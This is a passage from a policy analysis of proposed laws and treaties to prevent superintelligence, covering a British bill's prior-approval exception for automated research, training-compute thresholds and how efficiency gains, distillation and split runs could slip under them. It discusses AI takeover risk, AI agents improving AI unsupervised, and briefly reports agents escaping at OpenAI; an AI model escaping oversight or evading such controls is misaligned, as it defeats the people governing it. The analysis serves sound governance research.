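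The definition would also cover some much older techniques. Since the 2010s, researchers have used software that automatically tries thousands of network designs and keeps the best. The software adapts and determines the design, and nobody approves each attempt. A researcher could argue that approving the whole search in advance was enough, but that depends on what counts as a "material stage".

Prior approval has an advantage over later review, which can find problems late. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders noted that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover its agents' escape in July. Requiring a human signature before each stage also slows the work. If agents could finish a stage in two hours but staff approved new stages only each morning, the agents would complete one stage a day instead of twelve. The signature identifies someone responsible and gives inspectors a record to examine.

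The signature is much weaker evidence that anyone understood the research. If agents submit 240 proposals a day and one employee spends eight hours reviewing them, each gets two minutes. The employee may also know less about the subject than the agents do and may never have rejected a proposal. Under section 5, "nominal or perfunctory" involvement would not count, but section 6 omits those words, so a court might infer that Parliament meant a quick signature to be enough. The company could also make each stage a month long, leaving the agents to make thousands of decisions between signatures.

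The phrase "objectives, agenda, designs or methods" is also weak because "or" makes it unclear whether staff must approve all of these or just one. If approving the objective were enough, a company could approve "make the next model better" and let the agents decide everything else. The law should require someone with the time and information to refuse to approve both the objectives and the methods, and it should limit how much the agents can do before asking again. This would create new disputes about whether a reviewer had enough time, but a court could at least consult the records.

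The published draft also contains numbering errors, one of which affects this exception. The duty to list automated research appears as section 6(1)(c) when it should be a separate subsection (2), so the later subsections are numbered one too low. As a result, the definition of material autonomy applies "for the purposes of subsection (3)", but subsection (3) is the definition itself. Read literally, the exception for prior approval would have no effect, and a company whose staff approved every stage could still be guilty. The same error could let ministers add new lines of research without an approving vote in Parliament, because the voting requirement also refers to the wrong subsection. In section 20, the fine for neglecting precautions refers to section 13(7), a duty on ministers, instead of the offence in section 13(9).

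Judges can correct obvious drafting mistakes, as the House of Lords confirmed in *Inco Europe v First Choice Distribution* (2000), but the court also recognised that criminal laws may call for a stricter reading. The bill introduced in Parliament may not contain these errors. Pinsent Masons quoted the bill's definition of superintelligence with "capability" where the draft has "capabilities", which could indicate a revision or a copying error.

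### The research agents

In the research agents case, the company is probably safe under section 14 of the British bill because staff approve each stage, provided that they do so beforehand and approve the methods as well as the goal. It could still be charged with recklessness. If the company used the agents' design to train a model that was much better at hacking, section 8(2) would presume a substantial risk. Prosecutors could then use the signatures that protected the company under section 6 to show who had seen the plans and let the work continue.

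The company might not even need to train a new model. If a court treated the thousands of copies as one AI system, connecting them could itself be a material improvement in a precursor skill such as hacking.

The Beijing red line could lead to a different result because it concerns what the agents are able to do. If they can improve AI without human approval and assistance, the company has crossed the line even if it never lets them do so. *A Narrow Path* would forbid the project simply because AI systems would be improving AI. Casar's description of the American bill is harder to apply. The agents do nearly all the work of developing new AI, but the company could argue that they aren't doing it "instead of humans" because a human still has to approve each stage.

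## Training compute as the legal line

A legal limit on how many calculations a developer may use in training would leave less room for dispute than a rule that depends on whether a model hacks "independently" or whether an employee really approved an experiment, which lawyers could argue about for months. Most of the proposals therefore include a figure for training compute, but the figures range from 10^21 to 10^27 FLOP and have very different legal effects.

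### Why drafters choose compute

Scher and colleagues would rather limit training according to what the finished model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. Developers plan their compute in advance because they have to book and pay for the chips, so a regulator can refuse permission for a training run before a dangerous model exists.

Compute also leaves physical traces. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure whether agencies could find one with 1,000, and they expect that finding fewer than 100 chips would be quite difficult.

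A numerical limit also makes compliance a yes-or-no question. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground above 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent, because a numerical cap avoids disputes over what vaguer terms mean. The comparison makes compute look like a slightly better measure than it is, though, because a bomb's yield directly measures its destructive power, while training compute is only one of the things that make a model powerful.

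### Estimating a training run

For an ordinary language model, the standard estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

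Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure Meta published. Meta chose the parameter count and the token count, so it could have told a regulator before training that the run would exceed 10^25 FLOP.

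For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the parameters used, because this reflects the calculations the chips performed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A regulator who used the advertised size of 671 billion would get 6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 18 times the correct figure.

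An inspector can check a developer's compute estimate against its chip use. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for the main training run, on chips that match the H100's speed for this work. At full speed, they could have performed about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the estimate implies that they ran at 35% of that speed, which is normal. If DeepSeek had declared only 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the implied rate would have been 3%, and an inspector would have good reason to ask what else the chips were doing.

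### The limits in MIRI's agreement

The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present at the facility and approve each mid-sized run in writing, after checking that the code used only techniques on an official list. The agreement's technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and halt the run if the model's abilities looked worrying.

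The limit of 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities supports these rules. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% utilisation, as assumed for the test cases, 16 chips perform 6.4 × 10^15 useful operations a second. Dividing each threshold by that rate gives the time an unmonitored developer would need to reach it.

| Training compute | Rule in MIRI's agreement | Time on 16 H100s |
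|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring required above this | 18 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | Limit on further training of an existing model | 6 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | Limit on any training run | 5 years |

Scher and colleagues calculate that training would take 7.3 days for 10^22 FLOP and two years for 10^24 FLOP. They assume 50% utilisation and a less precise number format that lets the chips work about twice as fast. A model that took two years to train would probably be out of date when it was finished, so the chip limit protects the upper threshold fairly well.

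The chip limit does little to enforce the lower training threshold. Someone could exceed 10^22 FLOP in under three weeks on unmonitored chips, without the required approval. Scher and colleagues accept this because models of that size have so far seemed harmless. Further training of existing models is more troubling. An owner of 16 chips could give a powerful model the largest permitted amount in six months, or in about ten weeks on their faster assumptions. They acknowledge that the limit might have to fall to eight chips, but smaller clusters are harder to find.

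### What each proposal does with its figure

Andrea Miotti, who now leads ControlAI, made the earliest of these proposals in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Miotti also set the main limit at 10^24 FLOP, but his treaty would ban possessing and using AI systems above that level as well as developing them, so OpenAI would have had to switch off GPT-4. MIRI's agreement lets people keep using existing models.

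Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposed a much higher cap in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). His proposal would ban training above 10^27 FLOP and limit the speed at which a system may run to 10^20 operations a second, about the maximum speed of 100,000 H100s.

The European Union's AI Act uses a training-compute threshold to impose duties on developers. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can try to persuade the Commission that the presumption is wrong.

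In the United States, S. 2938 sets its line at 10^26 operations and would fine developers at least $1 million a day for failing to take part in its testing programme. The summary of the Sanders and Casar bill describes the pause but gives no compute figure. The Standard reports that the pause in the House bill covers systems trained with "at least" 10^25 operations, while Landes reports "more than" 10^25.

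| Proposal | Training compute | What happens above the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty | 10^21 | Safety regulation |
| Miotti's treaty | 10^24 | Ban on development, possession and use |
| MIRI's agreement | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring |
| MIRI's agreement | 10^24 | Ban on training |
| Aguirre's proposal | 10^27 | Ban on training |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties for general-purpose models |
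| S. 2938 | 10^26 | Compulsory testing programme |
| Sanders-Casar House bill | 10^25 (reported) | Temporary pause |

Miotti's and MIRI's proposals would both ban training at a tenth of the compute at which the EU starts requiring safety tests, while Aguirre's would set the limit above the EU threshold. One might expect a ban to have the higher threshold, because banning a harmless model does more harm than testing it. The lower limit makes sense only if missing one dangerous model would be far worse than banning many harmless ones, as it would be if the takeover premise is right.

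### Where known models fall

Companies rarely publish their training compute now, so some of the best-known figures are estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development.

| Model | Approximate training compute |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 |
| ESM3, a protein model (2024) | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3 × 10^24 |
| gpt-oss-120B (2025) | 5 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 (estimate) |
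| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 (estimate) |

MIRI's agreement would have allowed GPT-3, with approval, and banned everything below it in the table unless the technical body made an exception. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Grok 4 is about the size of the large frontier model in the test cases, so companies were already building models of that size in 2025.

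### What counts towards the total

A compute threshold is not exact until the law specifies which calculations to count. Developers now improve models in many ways after the main training run, and some of the most effective methods need little compute or use compute that a simple definition would not count.

Fine-tuning means giving a finished model further training for a particular purpose. Suppose a hospital wants to fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B on medical records using 10^20 FLOP. MIRI's agreement would allow this without approval. The hospital would have to wait under the Sanders-Casar pause, which, according to The Standard, covers any fine-tuning of a covered model. The European Commission's guidelines fall between the two. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

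Developers can also fine-tune a model repeatedly. MIRI's Article IV limits each run but has no rule for adding successive runs together. A developer could seek approval for ten rounds of further training on one model at 9 × 10^22 FLOP each, a total of 9 × 10^23, without any round exceeding the limit of 10^23. The inspectors could withhold approval, but a cumulative limit for each model would be safer than relying on them to notice the pattern.

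In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the training process rewards the successful attempts. Much of the compute goes into producing the attempts, including the failures, so a developer who counted only the successful ones could greatly understate the total. MIRI's definition of a training run explicitly includes reinforcement learning, though it would be clearer if it mentioned failed attempts.

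Synthetic data is training material written by another AI. Suppose a model that uses 100 billion parameters writes 10 trillion tokens. At about two operations per parameter for each token, this takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a new 10-billion-parameter model on this material takes another 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The total is well above 10^24 if the writing counts and below it otherwise. MIRI defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, which writing text doesn't do, so the new model would probably be legal if inspectors approved it. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data.

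Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, makes the problem worse. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model, to train several smaller models. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, training a 32-billion-parameter model on them twice would take only about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. DeepSeek reported that its distilled model of that size beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. A law could count the larger model's training compute as part of the distilled model's. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 took a similar approach, covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. DeepSeek's distilled models almost certainly cost less than that to train.

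Developers can also merge models by averaging their parameters or joining parts of them, which takes almost no compute. If two models each took 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, the merged model contains the results of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Averaging isn't training in the ordinary sense, so the law would have to explicitly count both models' training compute toward the merged model's total. The same rule should cover a developer who trains ten specialist models separately and links them with software that sends each question to the right one.

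A developer might also split a single training run across several sites. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained a model called INTELLECT-1 over the internet, using up to 112 H100s on three continents. The model had 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, so the run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, six times the level at which MIRI's agreement requires approval. The chips were in machines of eight, so if each machine had been in a separate building, no building would have exceeded the 16-chip limit. MIRI's definition would still cover the network, because it includes chips "networked to perform workloads together", but inspectors would find it harder to detect than a data centre.

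Number formats matter for compute limits because chips run faster with less precise numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Miotti's treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, which developers now use for only a small part of training, so a literal reading would leave most of a modern training run uncounted. S. 2938 avoids this by counting all "integer or floating-point operations", whatever their precision. MIRI's agreement counts the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer gains nothing by changing format.

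The last rule concerns models that already exist when the ban begins. MIRI classes any further training of them as post-training, which is limited to 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues think governments can't stop people from using models they have already downloaded but can stop them from making large modifications. According to DeepSeek's 2025 paper in *Nature*, turning DeepSeek-V3 into R1, which reasons at length before answering, took about 147,000 chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, that would be about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Chips usually work less efficiently in reinforcement learning, and at 20% the total would be just over the limit. The rule would therefore probably have prohibited creating R1 from V3, but not distilling R1 into smaller models afterwards.

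### A filter or a measure of danger

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the best-known defence of such thresholds, argues that compute is the best available way to pick out the models that deserve a regulator's attention. Compute roughly correlates with ability and risk, developers can estimate it early, and outsiders can verify it. Alternatives have worse problems. For example, a test of dangerous abilities is closer to what a regulator cares about, but it can't be run until there is a model to test.

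Heim and Koessler want the threshold to work as a first filter. A company whose model exceeded it would notify the regulator and evaluate the model, and the results would help determine which precautions were needed. They warn against using compute alone to choose the precautions. The EU's AI Act and S. 2938 mostly follow this approach. MIRI's ban does not, because it normally prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP on the basis of compute alone.

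Sara Hooker, then head of the research laboratory Cohere For AI, doubted that the thresholds would work even as a way of finding risky models. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly. She points out that Llama 3 8B outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B, released less than a year earlier. Better data and training after the main run can also improve a model without adding much to its total compute. Hooker recommends thresholds that are updated as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk.

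Hooker's strongest point is that nobody can say which abilities will appear at which scale, so she sees little reason to trust any particular compute threshold. Scher and colleagues at MIRI agree that the dangerous level is unknown, but they see this as a reason to set the threshold low. Hooker's argument is more damaging to a testing programme, which depends on sorting models well, than to a ban whose drafters already expect to prohibit many harmless systems. But it also damages the case for a ban if models trained with less compute than even a low threshold can be dangerous.

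Later developments have supported parts of both arguments. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model, because OpenAI had put more effort into later stages of training. This counts against ranking models by compute, but it counts less against Heim and Koessler's use of compute as a filter, which only needs to catch both models.

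A compute threshold can also cover too many models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. They expected a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run so far to cover about 14 to 16 new models a year. A regulator with a small staff might prefer this relative threshold, but it would be a poor basis for a ban because the permitted level would rise whenever somebody trained a bigger model.

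The philosopher Toby Ord raised another problem in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Developers can now get better results by using more compute each time a model answers a question, and limits on training don't cover that compute. The research agents in the test cases are an extreme example, because thousands of copies of an existing model could run without adding to its training compute. Of the proposals in the table, only Aguirre's includes a numerical limit on how fast a system may run, and even 10^20 operations a second would allow a great many agents.

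### How a proxy drifts from its purpose

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI call the general problem "governance misspecification" in their 2024 paper of that name. Some rules regulate a proxy because the real target is hard to define or measure. Such a rule is misspecified when obeying it no longer serves the rule's purpose. This can happen because the rule was drafted carelessly or because the technology changed in a way the drafters did not foresee.

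American export controls on AI chips show how quickly companies can design around a technical limit. In October 2022, to slow China's development of advanced AI, the US government restricted sales to China of chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with versions for the Chinese market that exchanged data more slowly but calculated about as fast. These were legal until the government dropped the data-exchange test a year later, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them.

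Nvidia did what the rule allowed, and AI developers would have similar reasons to move their work into whatever a compute law leaves out. They will use more synthetic data if the compute used to generate it doesn't count, and train models in pieces if the law doesn't cover merging. This makes training compute a worse proxy for ability over time, even if it was a good one when the law passed, because past figures relating the two come from developers who had no legal reason to keep their compute down. Gains in algorithmic efficiency weaken the proxy further, even when no one is trying to avoid the law.

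A fixed compute limit can also become too strict over time. As chips get cheaper, more companies will be able to train ordinary specialist models above 10^24 FLOP, and the limit will cover these models even though they have little to do with superintelligence.

Miotti's treaty describes its thresholds as "imperfect proxies" that states are expected to update. S. 2938 would require the Energy Secretary to propose ways of keeping the rules effective as algorithms improve. A drafter could also forbid any arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid the compute limit, as some tax laws do. That would help against merging and split runs, but courts would have to judge developers' motives, so the rule would lose some of the certainty that made compute attractive.

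### The large frontier model and the narrow specialist

The large frontier model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and the narrow specialist took exactly 10^25.

| Proposal | Large frontier model | Narrow specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty | Banned | Banned |
| MIRI's agreement | Banned | Banned unless the technical body authorises it |
| Aguirre's proposal | Below the training cap | Below the training cap |
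| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties | No systemic-risk duties |
| S. 2938 | Compulsory testing | Not covered |
| Sanders-Casar pause | Paused | Paused if the figure is "at least" 10^25 |

Every proposal except Aguirre's would at least regulate the large model, and an inspector could apply the rule without deciding whether the model was superintelligent. Aguirre's cap does not cover the model because he set the limit at twice its training compute. His training limit would have failed if a model of this size proved capable of taking over, while MIRI's limit would have banned something useful if the model proved as controllable as today's.

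The protein-design model falls right on the American threshold, so whether it is covered depends on whether the rule says "at least" or "more than". This wording matters little in practice, because nobody can estimate a large training run to the last operation and a sensible developer would stay well below the threshold. The larger problem is that the pause could cover a protein-design tool at all, since a rule based only on compute applies equally to protein-design tools and chatbots. The EU avoids this by applying its threshold only to general-purpose models.

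Specialized models have already reached this range. ESM3, which designs proteins, took about 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so it would have exceeded MIRI's limit by 7%. MIRI's technical body could make an exception for such a model, but an official would then have to predict its capabilities before it was trained, which the compute limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

A stricter compute threshold for biology models would be out of place in a ban on superintelligence, since a model that can only design proteins isn't going to take over a government. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, included such a threshold. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set the figure at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The specialist would have been 100 times over that lower figure.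 The lower figure made sense for a rule about biological weapons, because a modest protein model can be dangerous in that way.

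## How efficiency gains put dangerous systems below the line

A compute limit stays where its drafters put it while developers learn to do more with each operation. If some fixed ability takes C operations of training today, and that amount falls by a factor of g every year, then after t years:

compute needed = C / g^t

Suppose an ability that could threaten human control takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, and the law bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers can reach the ability legally once training becomes 100 times more efficient. That takes 4.2 years if efficiency triples every year, and just over one year if it grows 60-fold every year.

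Scher and colleagues use an efficiency gain of threefold a year. They point out that to keep the same abilities out of reach, the size of chip cluster that inspectors must monitor would also have to shrink by a factor of three each year. Their limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to five after one year, and after three years a single chip would exceed it.

### Estimating the rate

The factor of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected results for 231 language models tested on how accurately they predict the next word in standard collections of text. They then fitted a formula relating this accuracy to model size, amount of training data and year of publication. The year accounts for improvements other than increases in model size and data. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every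 eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. The transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, although the confidence interval runs from 3.3 to 45.7.

Predicting the next word is a narrow measure of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into a single scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They assume that

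score = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of a developer's methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, and got 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Developers could therefore reach the same score each year with e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times less compute. The weak point is k, which rests on 12 models from three families. One family implies a factor of 4 and another a factor of 20, and with statistical error the range is 1 to 50.

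Aaron Scher, one of the drafters of MIRI's agreement, used a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher took models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each of a series of scores on a composite index of ten tests, plotted the least compute anyone had used to reach that score by each date. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on an average that gave more weight to the better-documented scores.

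Some of the individual trend lines are not believable. One shows the compute needed to reach a given score falling 30,000-fold a year, partly because it starts with Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with much less. Training methods had not improved that much in a week. Scher's best guess, after considering other studies, is a 20-fold fall per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. A critic who called the method unreliable still forecast a thirteenfold fall over the following year.

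The lowest estimate, an efficiency improvement of 1.57 times a year, comes from experiments by Patel and Han (2026). In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, they trained small models with the methods and data typical of each year from 2019 to 2025, using no more than 10^19 FLOP for each. Better data improved efficiency by a factor of 12 over the whole period, and better model design by a factor of 3.7.

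| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor | Time for 10^26 to fall to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, main training run only | 1.57 | 10.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Main training run only | 3 | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly the main run, without distilled models | 6 | 2.6 years |
| Scher, median | Later training and distilled models included | 16 | 1.7 years |
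| Scher, weighted average | The same | 60 | 1.1 years |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. The 2024 estimate leaves out everything developers do to a model after the main training run, and developers have worked hard on those later stages since then. Scher counts the gains from those stages and includes small models trained using larger ones. Scher also follows the most efficient model at each date, so underestimating one model's compute can distort the whole trend. Companies may also prepare newer models for popular tests, which would make progress look faster than it is.

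Anson Ho, a lead author of both the 2024 and the 2025 study, reviews this evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and calls it "pretty shoddy". The 2024 study treated every company's methods as equally good at any given date, so Ho accepts that progress may have been as much as nine times slower than it suggested. Ho's best guess is still that efficiency improves by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. At a factor of 10, the ability in the example would become legal to train after two years.

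There may also be no single value of g to find, because efficiency gains can depend on the size of the model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) rebuilt older model designs and compared them with modern ones. Most of the improvements they tested saved less than half the compute, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of 10. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the design it replaced, grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the performance target rose. They estimate that the transformer and a later correction to the balance between model size and data account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct up to 2023 (measured in logarithms). They put the total gain at a factor of 2.1 a year for the largest models and much less for small ones. These estimates required extrapolating the LSTM results roughly 100,000-fold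 in compute, so the exact figures deserve little trust.

### Matching an old ability and reaching a new one

Scher's estimate concerns catch-up, which means reaching an ability that somebody else's model already has. Catch-up may well be faster than reaching an ability that no model has had before, because a developer can use the existing model to write training data and already knows that the goal is achievable.

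The kind of progress a drafter should worry about depends on the danger. If the fear is that criminals will use AI to design a pathogen, catch-up is the main problem, because each fall in cost gives more people an ability that large companies already have. If the fear is an AI takeover, the first system able to take over matters most, because the cost of building a second is irrelevant if the first succeeds. While a ban is working, nobody has built that first system, so developers have no superintelligence to copy. A rate of 60 would then exaggerate how quickly they were approaching one.

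AI systems would keep getting more capable even if a ban froze training compute. Ho and colleagues estimate in their 2025 study that leading models gained about 0.55 points a year on their scale, and that better methods and data would have produced about 0.3 points a year with training compute held constant. On those figures, freezing compute would slow progress by a little under half. The 0.3 figure is very uncertain and could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5.

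MIRI's limit is stricter than a freeze because it allows only a five-hundredth of the compute used to train the large frontier model. Permitted training runs would match that model after about 5.7 years if efficiency improved by a factor of 3 each year, or 3.5 years at a factor of 6, and could surpass it only after that.

Catch-up affects the risk of AI takeover indirectly. If a model good enough to do AI research became cheap to train, thousands of groups could use copies of it to work on the next advance, and inspectors could not watch them all.

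### Other routes under a training limit

Developers can also make a system more capable without a bigger training run. The evidence for these methods ranges from good measurements to guesswork.

The best-measured route, which Ord raised, is to use more computation each time a model answers a question. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models did as well on hard science and mathematics questions as ordinary models trained with about ten times the compute. These models give longer answers, which the user pays for.

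MIRI's limit would have banned one model from the Chinese company Alibaba and allowed, with approval, a newer and better one. The newer model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, roughly a tenth of what Qwen2.5-72B had taken seven and a half months earlier. Scher found that the two were about equal before their final stages of training, and that the newer one was clearly better once it could reason, though it also cost more to run because it wrote much more text.

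Scher doubts that the cost of running a model will protect anyone, and cites a study in which AI wrote working software exploits for about $24 each. A critic replied that the cost matters for harder and more valuable tasks. Nobody has measured whether using more computation to run a model of roughly human ability could make it superintelligent. If it could, a limit on training would not help much. Scher and colleagues accept that controlling how people use models would require more invasive measures.

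Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a larger one, also saves a lot of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. But imitation alone does not take a developer beyond the best model available to copy. One commenter on Scher's estimate concluded that the outlook for regulators is less dire if distillation explains most of the recent savings, because someone must first use far more compute to train the original model.

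That is reassuring about superintelligence but much less so about the abilities of today's models. Because MIRI's agreement leaves existing models in use, people could train small models to copy ones trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP. Companies can block access to models they keep on their own computers, as Anthropic reportedly did to OpenAI's employees with Claude, but not to models people have already downloaded.

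The evidence on scaffolds is rougher. Epoch AI lists a back-of-the-envelope estimate from 2023 that single improvements made after training, such as better prompting or giving a model tools, were usually equivalent to multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. Multiplying several of these gains together can overstate the total, because improvements often overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the design changes they had tested, including the switch to the transformer, they got a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

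The last route, an approach other than deep learning, is conjecture. Scher and colleagues fear that such a system would need far less compute. They have none to measure, but the human brain gives their fear some support. Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10^15 operations a second would probably be enough to match what a brain does. Thirty years at that speed comes to about 10^24 operations, the same as MIRI's limit. But a person starts life with a brain shaped by evolution, and nobody knows how to give a computer the same start.

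### Whether a limit would slow the gains

If researchers need large amounts of compute to find better methods, a limit on compute would also slow the fall in C, and the table above would be too pessimistic. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) argues that they do. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago tested three improvements that help models of any size, and together these produced a 3.5-fold gain on a small version of GPT-2. Methods that help only with a lot of compute, above all the transformer, have produced gains of 10 to 50 times or more. Josephson roughly estimates that these compute-dependent methods account for about 99% of past gains.

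A researcher with little compute might not recognise a method that helps mainly in large models. Multi-query attention, a way of saving memory, seemed to offer little in tests on small models in 2019 but later became important in large ones. Conversely, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Epoch AI says that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

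The argument is sound, but the models that these studies call large are often small by the standards of a ban. The largest model in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took about 2 × 10^19 FLOP to train, less than a four-hundredth of the level at which MIRI's agreement requires approval. Google DeepMind demonstrated the better balance between model size and data in 2022 with Chinchilla, a model trained with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. These two advances account for most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, and a limit of 10^24 FLOP on each training run would have allowed both. Gundlach and colleagues also calculated those gains for models trained with about 10^22 FLOP, so developers could have benefited from them while staying well under the limit.

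In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett, another drafter of MIRI's agreement, catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Researchers could have developed about half of them on eight H100s. He concluded that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, which weakens the case for a ban based only on compute. MIRI's agreement also restricts research.

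Improvements in data may be even harder to restrict with a compute limit. Patel and Han found that most of the gains they measured came from data, and a researcher can compare two ways of filtering web pages by training two small models. They warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor material too. They also note that most of the datasets they tested were selected from the same copy of the web, so easy improvements are finite.

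Scarce computing power can also encourage efficiency. DeepSeek, working under American export controls, trained V3 with less than a tenth of the chip-hours that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and on less powerful chips. Josephson observes that the methods that helped DeepSeek most work best at large scale, so tighter controls might have prevented them. But a company barred from training a bigger model has a strong incentive to work on efficiency.

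Another objection comes from Tom Davidson, who studies the automation of AI research. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though very few groups can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that what leading companies call a small experiment may use hundreds of H100 chips. Under MIRI's agreement, that many chips would have to be in a monitored facility, so the limit on chips might slow efficiency research more than the limit on training does.

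AI systems that do research could make all these rates out of date. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* warns that if AI can keep improving AI through software alone, limits on hardware will not prevent very powerful systems, and dangerous abilities may appear suddenly. Progress would keep speeding up if efficiency more than doubled each time total research effort doubled, and would run down if efficiency less than doubled. Existing estimates fall on both sides of that threshold.

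Ho, writing for Epoch AI, thinks the need for compute will probably prevent a runaway process, but puts about a 15% chance on an efficiency gain of roughly 100,000-fold in a single year. A gain of that size would cut the compute required for an ability from 10^26 FLOP to 10^21, which one H100 could perform in a month.

A limit near 10^24 would probably slow efficiency gains somewhat without stopping them. If it reduced the yearly efficiency gain from a factor of 3 to a factor of 2, for example, the ability in the first example would become legal to train after 6.6 years instead of 4.2. The extra 2.4 years would be a modest benefit for a law meant to last for decades.

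### The small efficient model

At 5 × 10^23 FLOP, the small efficient model is under every limit that bans or pauses large training runs in the proposals compared earlier. MIRI's agreement would still require approval, so inspectors would at least know about the training run. They would have much less reason to know about it if the cost fell below the agreement's lower threshold of 10^22 as well. Starting from the large model's 5 × 10^26, the different rates give these dates:

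| Yearly factor | Time to reach 5 × 10^23 FLOP | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 15.3 years | 24.0 years |
| 3 | 6.3 years | 9.8 years |
| 6 | 3.9 years | 6.0 years |
| 16 | 2.5 years | 3.9 years |
| 60 | 1.7 years | 2.6 years |

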